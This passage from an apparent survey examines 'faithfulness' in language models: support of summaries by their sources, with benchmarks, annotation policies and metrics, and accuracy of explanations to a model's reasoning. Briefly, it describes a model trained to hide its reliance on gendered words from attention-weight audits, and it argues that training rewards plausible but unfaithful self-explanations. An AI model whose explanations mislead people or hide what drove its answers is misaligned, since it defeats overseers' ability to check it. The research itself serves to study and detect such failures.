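Agreement among annotators can also hide the problem. In FaithBench, an earlier dataset from which Ding and colleagues took their documents, every annotator accepted a sentence about the 2014 Booker Prize shortlist, even though the article mentions only the prize's 46th year and the date has to come from elsewhere. FaithBench had the labels "benign" and "questionable" for grey areas, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) notes that annotators agreed poorly on when to use them.

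The Out-Dependent category is clearer, but it is too broad. If $E$ alone implies a sentence, then $D$ and $E$ together imply it too. "Paris is the capital of France", added to the end of a golf summary, would therefore get the same label as the sentence about Nicklaus. In the Nicklaus case, outside knowledge helps the reader understand what the article already conveys, while the sentence about Paris is an addition. Expanding "Mr Juncker" to his full name and title is somewhere between the two. Annotators therefore still need a policy for sentences in this category.

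The choice of policy greatly affects the results for strong models. Ding and colleagues classed 6% of GPT-5's sentences as fabricated or contradicting, and another 16% as Out-Dependent or ambiguous. From the same labels, a strict evaluator could report that about 22% of its sentences lack clear support, and a lenient one could report 6%. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 32% were fabricated or contradicting, so its failures are mostly plain errors.

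### Partly supported text

If the source supports only two of a summary's three sentences, the span definition and AIS both class the summary as unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether human annotators follow this rule. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, the strict rule takes the minimum, 0. An annotator who goes by a general impression does something closer to taking the mean, 0.67, and may call the summary faithful.

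Most datasets have only one human label for each summary, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge the individual sentences. They checked whether the human labels correlated better with the minimum or the mean of a summary's sentence judgements. The mean did better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks.

A noisy judge could produce this pattern by itself, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person check 492 sentences, and found that the models' error rates were too low to explain the pattern. HaluEval has a different problem. Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT, and if that is right, its labels aren't evidence about people.

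The manual review is more convincing. On AggreFact-Other, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, compared with 2% to 14% on the other benchmarks. A person checked 78 of the flagged sentences from all four benchmarks against their sources and found that 61 were unsupported.

Researchers usually rank automatic metrics by how well they agree with human labels. If annotators are lenient toward a summary with one error, an equally lenient metric will rank above one that follows the definition.

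### Scoring support automatically

Entailment classifiers are the oldest of the three main methods. They take two texts and predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In Maynez and colleagues' study, entailment scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness better than word overlap did.

To measure faithfulness, a classifier has to test whether the source entails the output. In the subway example, the output "The subway opened in late 1904" entails the source "the subway opened in 1904", so a classifier that tests the reverse direction would approve the unsupported "late". The reverse test would also reject nearly every good summary, because a summary doesn't entail the details it leaves out.

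A second method uses question answering. QAGS, a metric from 2020, generates questions from the summary, such as "When did the subway open?" A program then answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the document. The answers "late 1904" and "1904" don't match, which reveals the error. The method can find only errors that the questions cover, and it needs a reliable way to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

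The third method, now common, is to split the output into short claims and have a language model check each one against the source. The score is the share of claims that have support:

$$\text{faithfulness}(y, x) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that } x \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

In an example from the AIS guidelines, the source lists Bob Pettit and Kobe Bryant as the only players to win basketball's All-Star MVP award four times, and four others as winning it three times each. The output credits all six with four wins. Split by player, the output contains six claims, of which the source supports two, so the score is 2/6, or about 0.33. AIS classes the whole output as not attributable.

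The fraction gives more information than a yes or no, but it is easy to inflate. If the model adds three correct statements from the source, the score rises to 5/9, or about 0.56, although all four errors remain. The score also depends on how the program splits the text. In an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, a summary says that scientists run successful trials "and then" sequence the virus's DNA. A program that splits this into "scientists run successful trials" and "scientists sequence the DNA" drops the word "then", which contained the error, so it finds support for both claims and gives a perfect score. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries for this reason.

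Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. They had 28 models each summarize 1,800 conversations, and a language model split the 50,400 summaries into 1.1 million claims. Because the splitting model might add claims that weren't in a summary, three other models checked each claim against the summary it came from and rejected only 0.22%. A language model then checked the remaining claims against the conversations.

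All of these methods make mistakes. Ding and colleagues tested a range of detectors on their labelled sentences, excluding those whose status was unclear. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful sentences a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, scored 60.8%. GPT-5, with only the definitions in its prompt, scored 82.5% but still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences. GPT-5 may have had a slight advantage, because Ding and colleagues used it and four other models to find possible errors in the human labels.

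It is also a mistake to treat a support score as a measure of truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines benchmarks meant to test factual correctness but whose labels depend on agreement with a reference text. In one test, 52.9% of correct answers were wrongly labeled as hallucinations. Removing the extra detail from the answers lowered the figure to 23.2%, so much of what had been penalized was true elaboration.

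### Current results

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025) tests long answers about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. It has 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, and each prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. In the current version (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, *The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act as judges. An answer fails if any claim that needs support from the prompt lacks it.

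An answer also fails if it evades the request. For example, a user could ask for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a report, and a model could reply that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report fully supports this answer, but the user learns almost nothing from it. The benchmark therefore measures a minimum of usefulness as well as support.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 83.6% under the first version's judges. Both versions use the same prompts, but the second has new judges and a new judging prompt. These changes explain at least part of the difference, so the lower scores don't mean that models got worse.

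The new judges are also stricter than people. On a test set of 320 answers, human raters passed about 79%. The judges' precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 77% and GPT-5 about 64%. GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the answers that people considered grounded. A score near 70% on this benchmark therefore probably understates how often people would find an answer fully supported, though the ranking of the models may still be informative.

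Zhou and colleagues' faithfulness figures look much better, at 96.4% for GPT-5 and 96.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the difference probably comes from counting claims rather than whole summaries. Their summaries average about 22 claims. If each claim had an independent 96% chance of being supported, only about 41% of summaries would have no unsupported claims. The real share should be higher because errors probably cluster in particular summaries, but a model with 96% of its claims supported can still include an unsupported claim in a large share of its summaries.

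Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, uses its own classifier to score each summary as a whole from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that do. Vectara's new leaderboard, introduced just after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, uses more than 7,700 articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The rate excludes articles that a model refuses to summarize, so Vectara reports refusals separately.

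The stronger reasoning models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. This fits several earlier studies, reported by Wang and colleagues, in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on simple tasks. However, Vectara's prompt prohibits inference. A summary that included Harrison's inferred age would break that instruction but pass the AIS test, and models trained to reason may make such inferences more often. Vectara doesn't report how many flagged summaries are of this kind.

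Other leaderboards don't show the same pattern. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, and 15.9% for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. On FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 36.2%, below the 45.6% of GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. But GPT-5, also a reasoning model, scored far higher than both.

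These models differ in more than whether they reason, so comparisons between closely related models are better evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 covered more of the key facts than DeepSeek-V3, the related model without reasoning (71.7% against 60.1%), but was slightly less faithful (95.7% against 96.2%). The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was 1.4 points less faithful than the ordinary version, and the two versions of GLM-4.6 tied. Reasoning seems to help a model choose what to include, but it doesn't seem to make the model more faithful and may make it slightly less so. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect could be different in newer ones.

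These scores apply only to the final text. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tested small reasoning models that had to answer from a supplied passage, and found more unsupported content in the chain of thought than in the answers. Some correct answers followed reasoning that the passage didn't support.

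## Faithfulness of an explanation to the process behind an answer

An explanation of a model's answer is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind that answer. Later papers usually cite the version of this definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) use it to review more than 110 explanation methods in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, though they call it only a loose description. Researchers haven't agreed on what a network's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. They often define faithfulness by whichever test they run, and their results conflict.

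Much of this literature is about classifiers, and the explanations are often heat maps rather than text. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a classifier labels the review "This movie is great. I love it." as positive. A heat map scores each word by how much it contributed to the label, with the highest scores on "great" and "love". The heat map is faithful if the classifier relied on those two words. A neural network can hold information it doesn't use, so finding the words represented inside it doesn't show that it relied on them. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded the tense of a sentence even though tense was irrelevant to the task.

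### A separate history

This use of "faithful" did not come from research on summaries. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 book on Harvey Friedman's work in mathematical logic, and Lyu and colleagues cite the same book for the definition. In logic, a theory T is interpretable in a theory S if there is a translation under which S proves every theorem of T. The interpretation is faithful if S proves the translation of no other statement in T's language. Visser (2021), in *Extension and Interpretability*, still uses the term this way. This relation between theories has nothing to do with explaining a neural network's decisions, so the citation is probably a mistake.

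Jacovi and Goldberg also mention a more likely source, a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin on explaining classifiers' predictions. Other researchers have called the property reliability, descriptive accuracy or fidelity. Carroll and Van Slype used "fidelity" for a translation's agreement with its original, but the two lines of research seem to have arrived at the word independently.

### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

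Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why it should be distinguished from faithfulness with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. Suppose the explanation cites the defendant's earlier convictions, but the model actually relied on the defendant's postcode. The judge would ignore the explanation if it were gibberish, but may pass a sentence that depends on it because it is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

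People can deliberately produce unfaithful explanations. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment with attention weights, numbers inside a network that control how much each word contributes to later calculations. Many researchers had read these weights as an explanation of the model's predictions. The experimenters trained a model to put very little weight on words such as "he" and "she" while still using them in its predictions. A user who checked the weights for gender bias would have found no sign of it.

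Either property can exist without the other. Lyu and colleagues point out that a complete copy of a model's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could understand. They also imagine asking users which words they would rely on, then presenting those words as the model's reasons. The users would find this explanation entirely plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model. An odd explanation is also hard to interpret. If a heat map for a movie review highlights "the" and "a", either the heat map is wrong or the model does rely on those words.

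Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the same two definitions to the self-explanations of large language models. They argue that training favours plausibility. These models learn from human writing and then from people's feedback on their responses, so they become good at producing reasoning that people find convincing. Nothing in that training checks whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The explanations may still be accurate, so the argument is a reason to test them rather than reject them.

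### Three assumptions behind the tests

Since researchers can't simply compare an explanation with the model's reasoning, they test for properties they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests.

| Assumption | Content | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. | A method is unfaithful if it explains two models with the same predictions differently, or if its explanation leads to different predictions from the model's. |
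| Prediction | On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. | A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. |
| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. | Heat maps can sometimes be faithful. |

Lyu and colleagues reject the model assumption, using sorting algorithms as a counterexample. One program sorts a list by inserting the items one at a time into their proper places. Another splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both produce the same output for every list, so the model assumption implies that they use the same reasoning process and should have the same explanation. But an accurate description of how one program works would be wrong for the other.

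The example refutes only half of the assumption. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the reasoning processes of two models $M_1$ and $M_2$. The half that survives is

$$R_1 = R_2 \;\Rightarrow\; M_1(x) = M_2(x) \text{ for every input } x$$

This is enough to justify testing whether the reasoning in an explanation leads to the model's answer. If it leads to a different answer, it can't be the model's reasoning. Researchers who judge explanations by how well they predict a model's answers rely on this half of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues consider such tests sensible, but they don't accept that models with the same outputs must have the same explanation.

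The distinction matters for a dispute about attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that copied another model's predictions but had different attention weights. Under the model assumption, this shows that attention weights are unfaithful explanations. But as in the sorting example, the copies may have reached the same predictions in a different way. A safer test is to replace a model's parameters with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on anything the model had learned.

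Lyu and colleagues challenge the prediction assumption by imagining two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A model labels both "cat" with similar confidence, but it could be relying on body shape in one and ear shape in the other, in which case the accurate explanations would differ. So an explanation that changes after a small change to the input may be unfaithful, or it may accurately describe reasoning that changed. Lyu and colleagues therefore advise against using stability as a measure of faithfulness. The test is even harder to apply to text, because replacing a single word is rarely a small change.

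The assumption also fails in the other direction, since the same reasoning can lead to opposite decisions on similar inputs. For example, a lender's program that approves applicants only if their credit score is at least 600 will approve an applicant with a score of 601 and reject one with 599.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that they don't necessarily endorse the linearity assumption. Researchers rely on it when they delete the words with the highest scores in a heat map and expect the prediction to change. The assumption can fail because words can contribute jointly. Suppose that either "great" or "love" in the movie review is enough for a positive label. Deleting only one of them leaves the label unchanged, so a tester who tried the words one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

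Deletion can also make an input so unnatural that the model's confidence drops for that reason alone. Lyu and colleagues describe a test of this in which researchers removed 90% of the input features from both training and test images and retrained the classifiers, which still reached decent accuracy. Some of the drops in earlier deletion tests may therefore have come from strange inputs rather than lost information. However, retraining doesn't fully solve the problem, because it creates a different model from the one that needed an explanation.

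### Why human judgement and correct answers don't count

Jacovi and Goldberg also set out rules for evaluating faithfulness. One is that people should not judge the quality of the explanations, because they don't know how the model reached its answer. If they did, they wouldn't need an explanation. Their ratings can only show how convincing an explanation is. Annotators can judge whether a summary is faithful because they can check it against the article.

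Another rule excludes "gold labels", the correct answers that people supply for a dataset. A faithful method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a model working on the juggler problem, where the correct answer is 4, halves 16 once, skips the second step and answers 8. A faithful explanation would contain the same mistake. An evaluator who compared explanations with the correct solution would mark this one down and prefer a correct derivation that the model never carried out. Similarly, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) treats accuracy and consistency as misleading signs of faithfulness in models that support clinical decisions.

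Jacovi and Goldberg similarly doubt evaluations based on how well people perform with explanations, because a convincing explanation can help users even if it is unrelated to the model's process. They also warn against assuming that a method is faithful because its design looks transparent. Researchers assumed this about attention weights before experiments cast doubt on it, and the assumption is just as tempting with a chain of thought.

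Some tests of explanations follow these rules. In one design that Lyu and colleagues describe, experimenters label a set of reviews at random, so that the content no longer predicts the labels. They then change every article in the "positive" reviews to "the" and every article in the "negative" ones to "a". A model that does better than chance on this data must be using the articles, so a faithful heat map should highlight them, even though a person would find that explanation absurd. The test depends on the experimenters' knowledge of what the model relied on, not on their opinion about what a good reason would be.

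This kind of test can show that a method is unfaithful, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the method is faithful. A method that finds a planted article may still fail on a natural review, where the model may combine many cues. Lyu and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of evaluation.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful interpretation, which they call a "unicorn". They reason that an explanation only approximates the process it describes, so it loses information. If there are more possible processes than explanations, at least two processes must share an explanation, by the pigeonhole principle. They conclude that the explanation and the reasoning will differ for some inputs.

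That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because "the model relied on the word 'great'" can be true of two networks that process the word in very different ways. An explanation shared by two different processes must leave out how they differ, but this makes it inaccurate only if a faithful explanation has to be complete.

Jacovi and Goldberg's practical argument is stronger. Under a strict standard, a single counterexample makes a method unfaithful, and researchers found counterexamples for one method after another. If every method fails, the standard doesn't help anyone choose between them. They want a measure that shows when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

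They suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness in two ways. One is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for classifying movie reviews but not for question answering. The other is by input, so that users could trust the explanations of some decisions even if the method fails on others. The judge needs the second measure, because a method that is accurate for 90% of defendants is of little use in a particular case unless the judge can tell whether that defendant is among the other 10%.

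Jacovi and Goldberg left the field to work out exactly how to measure degrees of faithfulness. Researchers have taken up the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees, as in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on turning a network's internal activity into text. But they still haven't agreed on a measure. Writing in late 2026, Sun describes validation as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

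### Do the assumptions fit current models?

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote before chatbots, when a typical model gave one label to each input. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for the self-explanations of large language models because all three assumptions do not hold. They still think faithfulness matters, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

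A model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice. Herrewijnen and colleagues see this as a problem for the model assumption, which relies on comparing models by their predictions. They ask researchers not to treat a single run as definitive.

Some of the variation is an unintended result of engineering. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment with a large Qwen3 model set to choose the most probable token every time. Given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, the model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

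The cause was rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When the researchers changed the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

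Experimenters who run their own models can therefore remove this source of variation, but generation is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. *CoRun* (2026) reports a method that is 15% to 324% faster than this approach. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the fix has to cover the whole serving system. *LLM-42* (2026) finds that developers mostly use deterministic generation for debugging and verification. People who test commercial chatbots usually can't count on deterministic generation.

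The rest of the variation comes from the random draw of each token. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, shows how to ask what a model would have done with a different prompt. Suppose it gave the output $y$ for the prompt $x$, and we want to know the probability of an output $y'$ for a changed prompt $x'$. His answer is

$$P^*(y' \mid x, y, x') = P_M(y' \mid x')$$

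The left side is the probability that the model would have produced $y'$ if the prompt had been $x'$, given what actually happened. The right side is the ordinary probability of $y'$ for the prompt $x'$. An experimenter can therefore estimate it by running the model many times on $x'$ and counting how often $y'$ appears. This works well for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but not for long answers that almost never repeat.

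Running each prompt many times can reveal an effect that a single run often misses. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, and picks A in 70% of runs when a phrase is in the prompt and in 30% when it isn't. If an experimenter runs each prompt once, the two answers will be the same 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and the phrase will seem to have no effect. A hundred runs of each prompt would make the effect obvious.

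So random answers don't refute the model assumption. We can restate it as a claim about models whose probabilities match for every answer, and the sorting example is still the reason to reject half of it. Random sampling is a bigger problem for the prediction assumption. Given the same prompt about the juggler, a model might halve 16 twice in one run and divide it by 4 in another, reaching the same answer both times. If each chain of thought is an accurate record of its own run, a test that requires identical explanations would wrongly judge at least one of them unfaithful.

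**Sensitivity to wording.** Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the prediction assumption because inputs that seem the same to people may not be similar for a language model. Removing a comma can change the answer, and so can asking for an explanation. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although the ranking of the models mostly held. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template around a question typically affects next-token scores more than the question itself does. Newer models still have this problem, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), though they may be sensitive to different things, such as the requested output format.

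Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. When they scored Gemma-2 on science questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes much of the remaining sensitivity to vague prompts and finds that clear instructions and worked examples reduce it.

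These results are more reassuring about benchmark scores than about tests of explanations, because an average can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers, and only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 templates, falling to 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. A tester who changes a prompt and sees a new answer still can't be sure that the content of the change caused it.

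The better reply is to use harmless rewordings as a control. Suppose they change a model's answer in 10% of cases, while removing the fact cited as the reason in its explanation changes the answer in 40%. The difference is evidence that the fact affected the answer. Researchers can also check whether their overall conclusion holds under rewording, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does for its finding that self-explanations help other models predict a model's behaviour.

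Under the prediction assumption, a model that makes different decisions on two similar inputs must have reasoned differently. A comma that changes the answer doesn't contradict this, because it may have changed the reasoning too. The comma would then be one of the causes of the answer, even though hardly any explanation would mention it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the linearity assumption because a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Models sometimes still label a review's sentiment after experimenters have removed every word that expresses sentiment. Deleting words can also make a model refuse the task, and a refusal reveals little about its original answer.

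Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation. Suppose a model gives "great" as its reason, and the label stays positive when that word is removed. The explanation may be unfaithful, but the model could also have relied on "great" when it was there and on another word, such as "love", or a guess once it was removed. The test shows that the model didn't need the word, but the model may still have used it.

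## Why the first definition does not carry over directly

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls an output unfaithful if it departs from the user's input or contradicts itself. Wang and colleagues cite the survey as an example of how researchers confuse the two definitions of faithfulness.

Huang and colleagues give three examples. A model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish replies that the capital is Paris. A model summarizing a passage that places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa places it in the mountains instead. A model solving $2x + 3 = 11$ correctly gets $2x = 8$, but then divides both sides by 2 and gets $x = 3$.

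The two definitions disagree about the equation. By Huang and colleagues' definition, the output is unfaithful because its last step contradicts the step before it. But if the model did divide 8 by 2 and get 3, the written step is an accurate record of a wrong calculation, so the reasoning is faithful by the other definition.

Huang and colleagues use "faithfulness" in its older sense, support from the input, and extend it to cover self-contradiction. They don't claim to measure whether written reasoning matches what the model did, so it is a little harsh to say they "confuse" the two senses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the word this way, and counts output as unfaithful if it conflicts with the instructions, with examples in the prompt or with earlier parts of the output.

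Wang and colleagues' survey contains clearer cases of confusion. Xu and colleagues had people label an output faithful if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, unfaithful if only the answer was, and false if the answer was wrong. QUIRE is a method that restates key information from the question before the model reasons, and its developers called an output faithful if the reasoning and answer were both correct or both incorrect. These rules are supposed to be about the model's reasoning, but neither compares the written reasoning with anything the model did.

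### The two notions compared

| | Input faithfulness | Reasoning faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| What is related to what? | An output and its source | An explanation and the process behind an answer |
| Who can check it? | Anyone who can read both | Nobody by reading alone, so researchers run experiments on the model |
| Does truth matter? | No, a summary can faithfully repeat an error | The explanation must be true of the model, but what the model relied on can be false |
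| Is omission a fault? | Usually not, unless it misleads or the task calls for a full account | Disputed, though many researchers object if an important cause is missing |
| Can bad reasoning be faithful? | Yes, if the source contains it | Yes, by most definitions |

An article can contain false claims about the world, so a summary can be faithful to it and still be false. An explanation of a model's answer describes the process that produced the answer, so if it matches that process, it is true. Reasoning faithfulness is therefore closer to factual correctness about the model than to input faithfulness.

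Neither kind of faithfulness has a simple rule about omission. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, counts a missing detail as a fault when the task requires a complete account of the input. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to include all the critical causes of the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that an explanation that omits a cue from the prompt may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

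In the July 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues required a faithful explanation to be "procedurally correct" as well as accurate about the model's decision process. By November 2026, they no longer treated sound reasoning as a strict requirement, because the model itself can reason incorrectly.

The later view is better, because a faithful explanation of a mistake has to contain the mistake. But the revision is incomplete, because the new version still lists soundness as one of four jointly necessary conditions. The other three are that the written steps matter to the answer, that the answer depends on them, and that they include all the critical causes.

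### The argument for using one definition

It seems possible to cover explanations by making one substitution in the definition of input faithfulness:

1. A text is faithful if its source supports every statement in it.
2. The source of an explanation is the process that produced the answer.
3. So an explanation is faithful if that process supports every statement in it.

In symbols, let $S(y)$ be the source of a text $y$:

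$$y \text{ is faithful} \iff S(y) \text{ supports } s \text{ for every statement } s \text{ in } y$$

Write $e$ for the explanation and $R$ for the process behind the answer. Premise 2 sets $S(e) = R$, and the conclusion follows.

The argument is valid only if "source" means the same thing in both premises, and it doesn't seem to. The source of a summary is a document whose content the summary conveys. For example, the BBC article about Zac Goldsmith contains claims about Goldsmith, and a faithful summary repeats some of them, so the summary is about Goldsmith rather than the article. An explanation, however, is about the process it explains, much as a review of the article would be about the article.

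A defender of the argument could call this a quibble and use "source" to mean whatever a text should be faithful to. That works only if it still makes sense to say that a computation "supports" a text.

### Can a computation support a statement?

The "according to this source" test works on an article because the article has content that a reader can compare with the statement. The operations inside a network, such as multiplying 0.3 by 1.7, are not claims, so it is unclear what "according to this multiplication" could mean.

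Tables and images don't consist of sentences either, but they can still support statements. The definition by Rashkin and colleagues allows a source to be part of a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and they tested it on descriptions of tables. In the table about Frank Lino, the entry "1938" isn't a statement by itself, but it supports one about his birth because of the label next to it. A photograph has no labels, but people can usually agree that it shows, say, two dogs on a beach.

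This reply shows that a source doesn't have to be written in language, but there must be an agreed way to read it. The numbers inside a network are like a table without headings. Researchers can try to add the headings, for example by finding a value that rises whenever a movie review contains praise and labeling it "praise". With that label, the numbers support a statement such as "the model registered the praise". But the label is the researchers' hypothesis, so the numbers support the statement only to the extent that the hypothesis is correct.

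The comparison with tables also fails for another reason. If a table of basketball statistics has 628 entries, "The table has 628 entries" is true of the table, but it isn't information that the table conveys about basketball. "I relied on the word 'great'" is similar, because it is about the process itself. We could repair the definition by requiring every statement in an explanation to be true of the process, instead of supported by it. That seems right, but it removes the "according to" test, which was the part of the first definition that people could use to check statements.

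### One computation, many descriptions

If an explanation has to be true of the process, there should be a fact about what the process is. Experiments have shown that this fact is hard to determine, even for a tiny network.

XOR is a logical function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", and accept either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tried to find out how it did so.

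They first searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85. For each part, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' values. This gave 535.8 readings on average and 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms, searching for places in the network where the internal values behaved as each algorithm required. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. In a larger set of experiments with different networks, none had just one logic-gate reading.

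These counts exaggerate the problem for explanations in words. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of units as two incompatible explanations, but a written explanation wouldn't mention the units. The networks were also tiny. When a network had to learn several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

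Two different algorithms both passed the tests, which is enough for the objection. Suppose the network could explain itself and said that it checked for at least one 1 and then ruled out two 1s. That explanation might be accurate under one description of the network and inaccurate under another, and the tests give no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that changing corresponding states has corresponding effects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result: under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm in this way if the mapping can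 be as complicated as one likes.

They also demonstrated this with language models that had random parameters and had learned nothing. They found mappings that scored 100% on a test of whether the models followed an algorithm for a simple grammatical task, so the score came entirely from the mappings. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, which are roughly weighted sums of the network's values, but evidence is growing that networks don't encode everything linearly. Any description of a network's computation therefore depends on an assumption about how the network encodes information.

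The faithful summaries of an article can all be true together, while the descriptions of the XOR network conflict, so pointing out that an article also has many faithful summaries does little to defend premise 2. Méloux and colleagues suggest a better defense, that the conflict may not matter. If people want an explanation in order to predict or control a model, several conflicting ones might serve equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and give identical predictions.

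Most explanations are also much less specific than an algorithm. A statement such as "the model relied on the word 'great'" can be true under several descriptions of the model's inner steps. The objection is therefore serious for explanations that claim to describe a procedure step by step, but much weaker for those that only name what affected the output.

### Who reads the source?

Support needs a reader, and Sun points out that nobody can directly observe the process behind an answer.

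*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a much more optimistic account, in which researchers can measure and change every variable inside a network with perfect precision, something nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. If so, the process is more open to inspection than almost anything else scientists study.

Both are right, but about different levels. Someone who runs the model can see every number, but explanations describe reasons and steps, which nobody can observe directly. Having all the numbers is like having an article in an undeciphered script. People who use a commercial model through a website don't even have the numbers.

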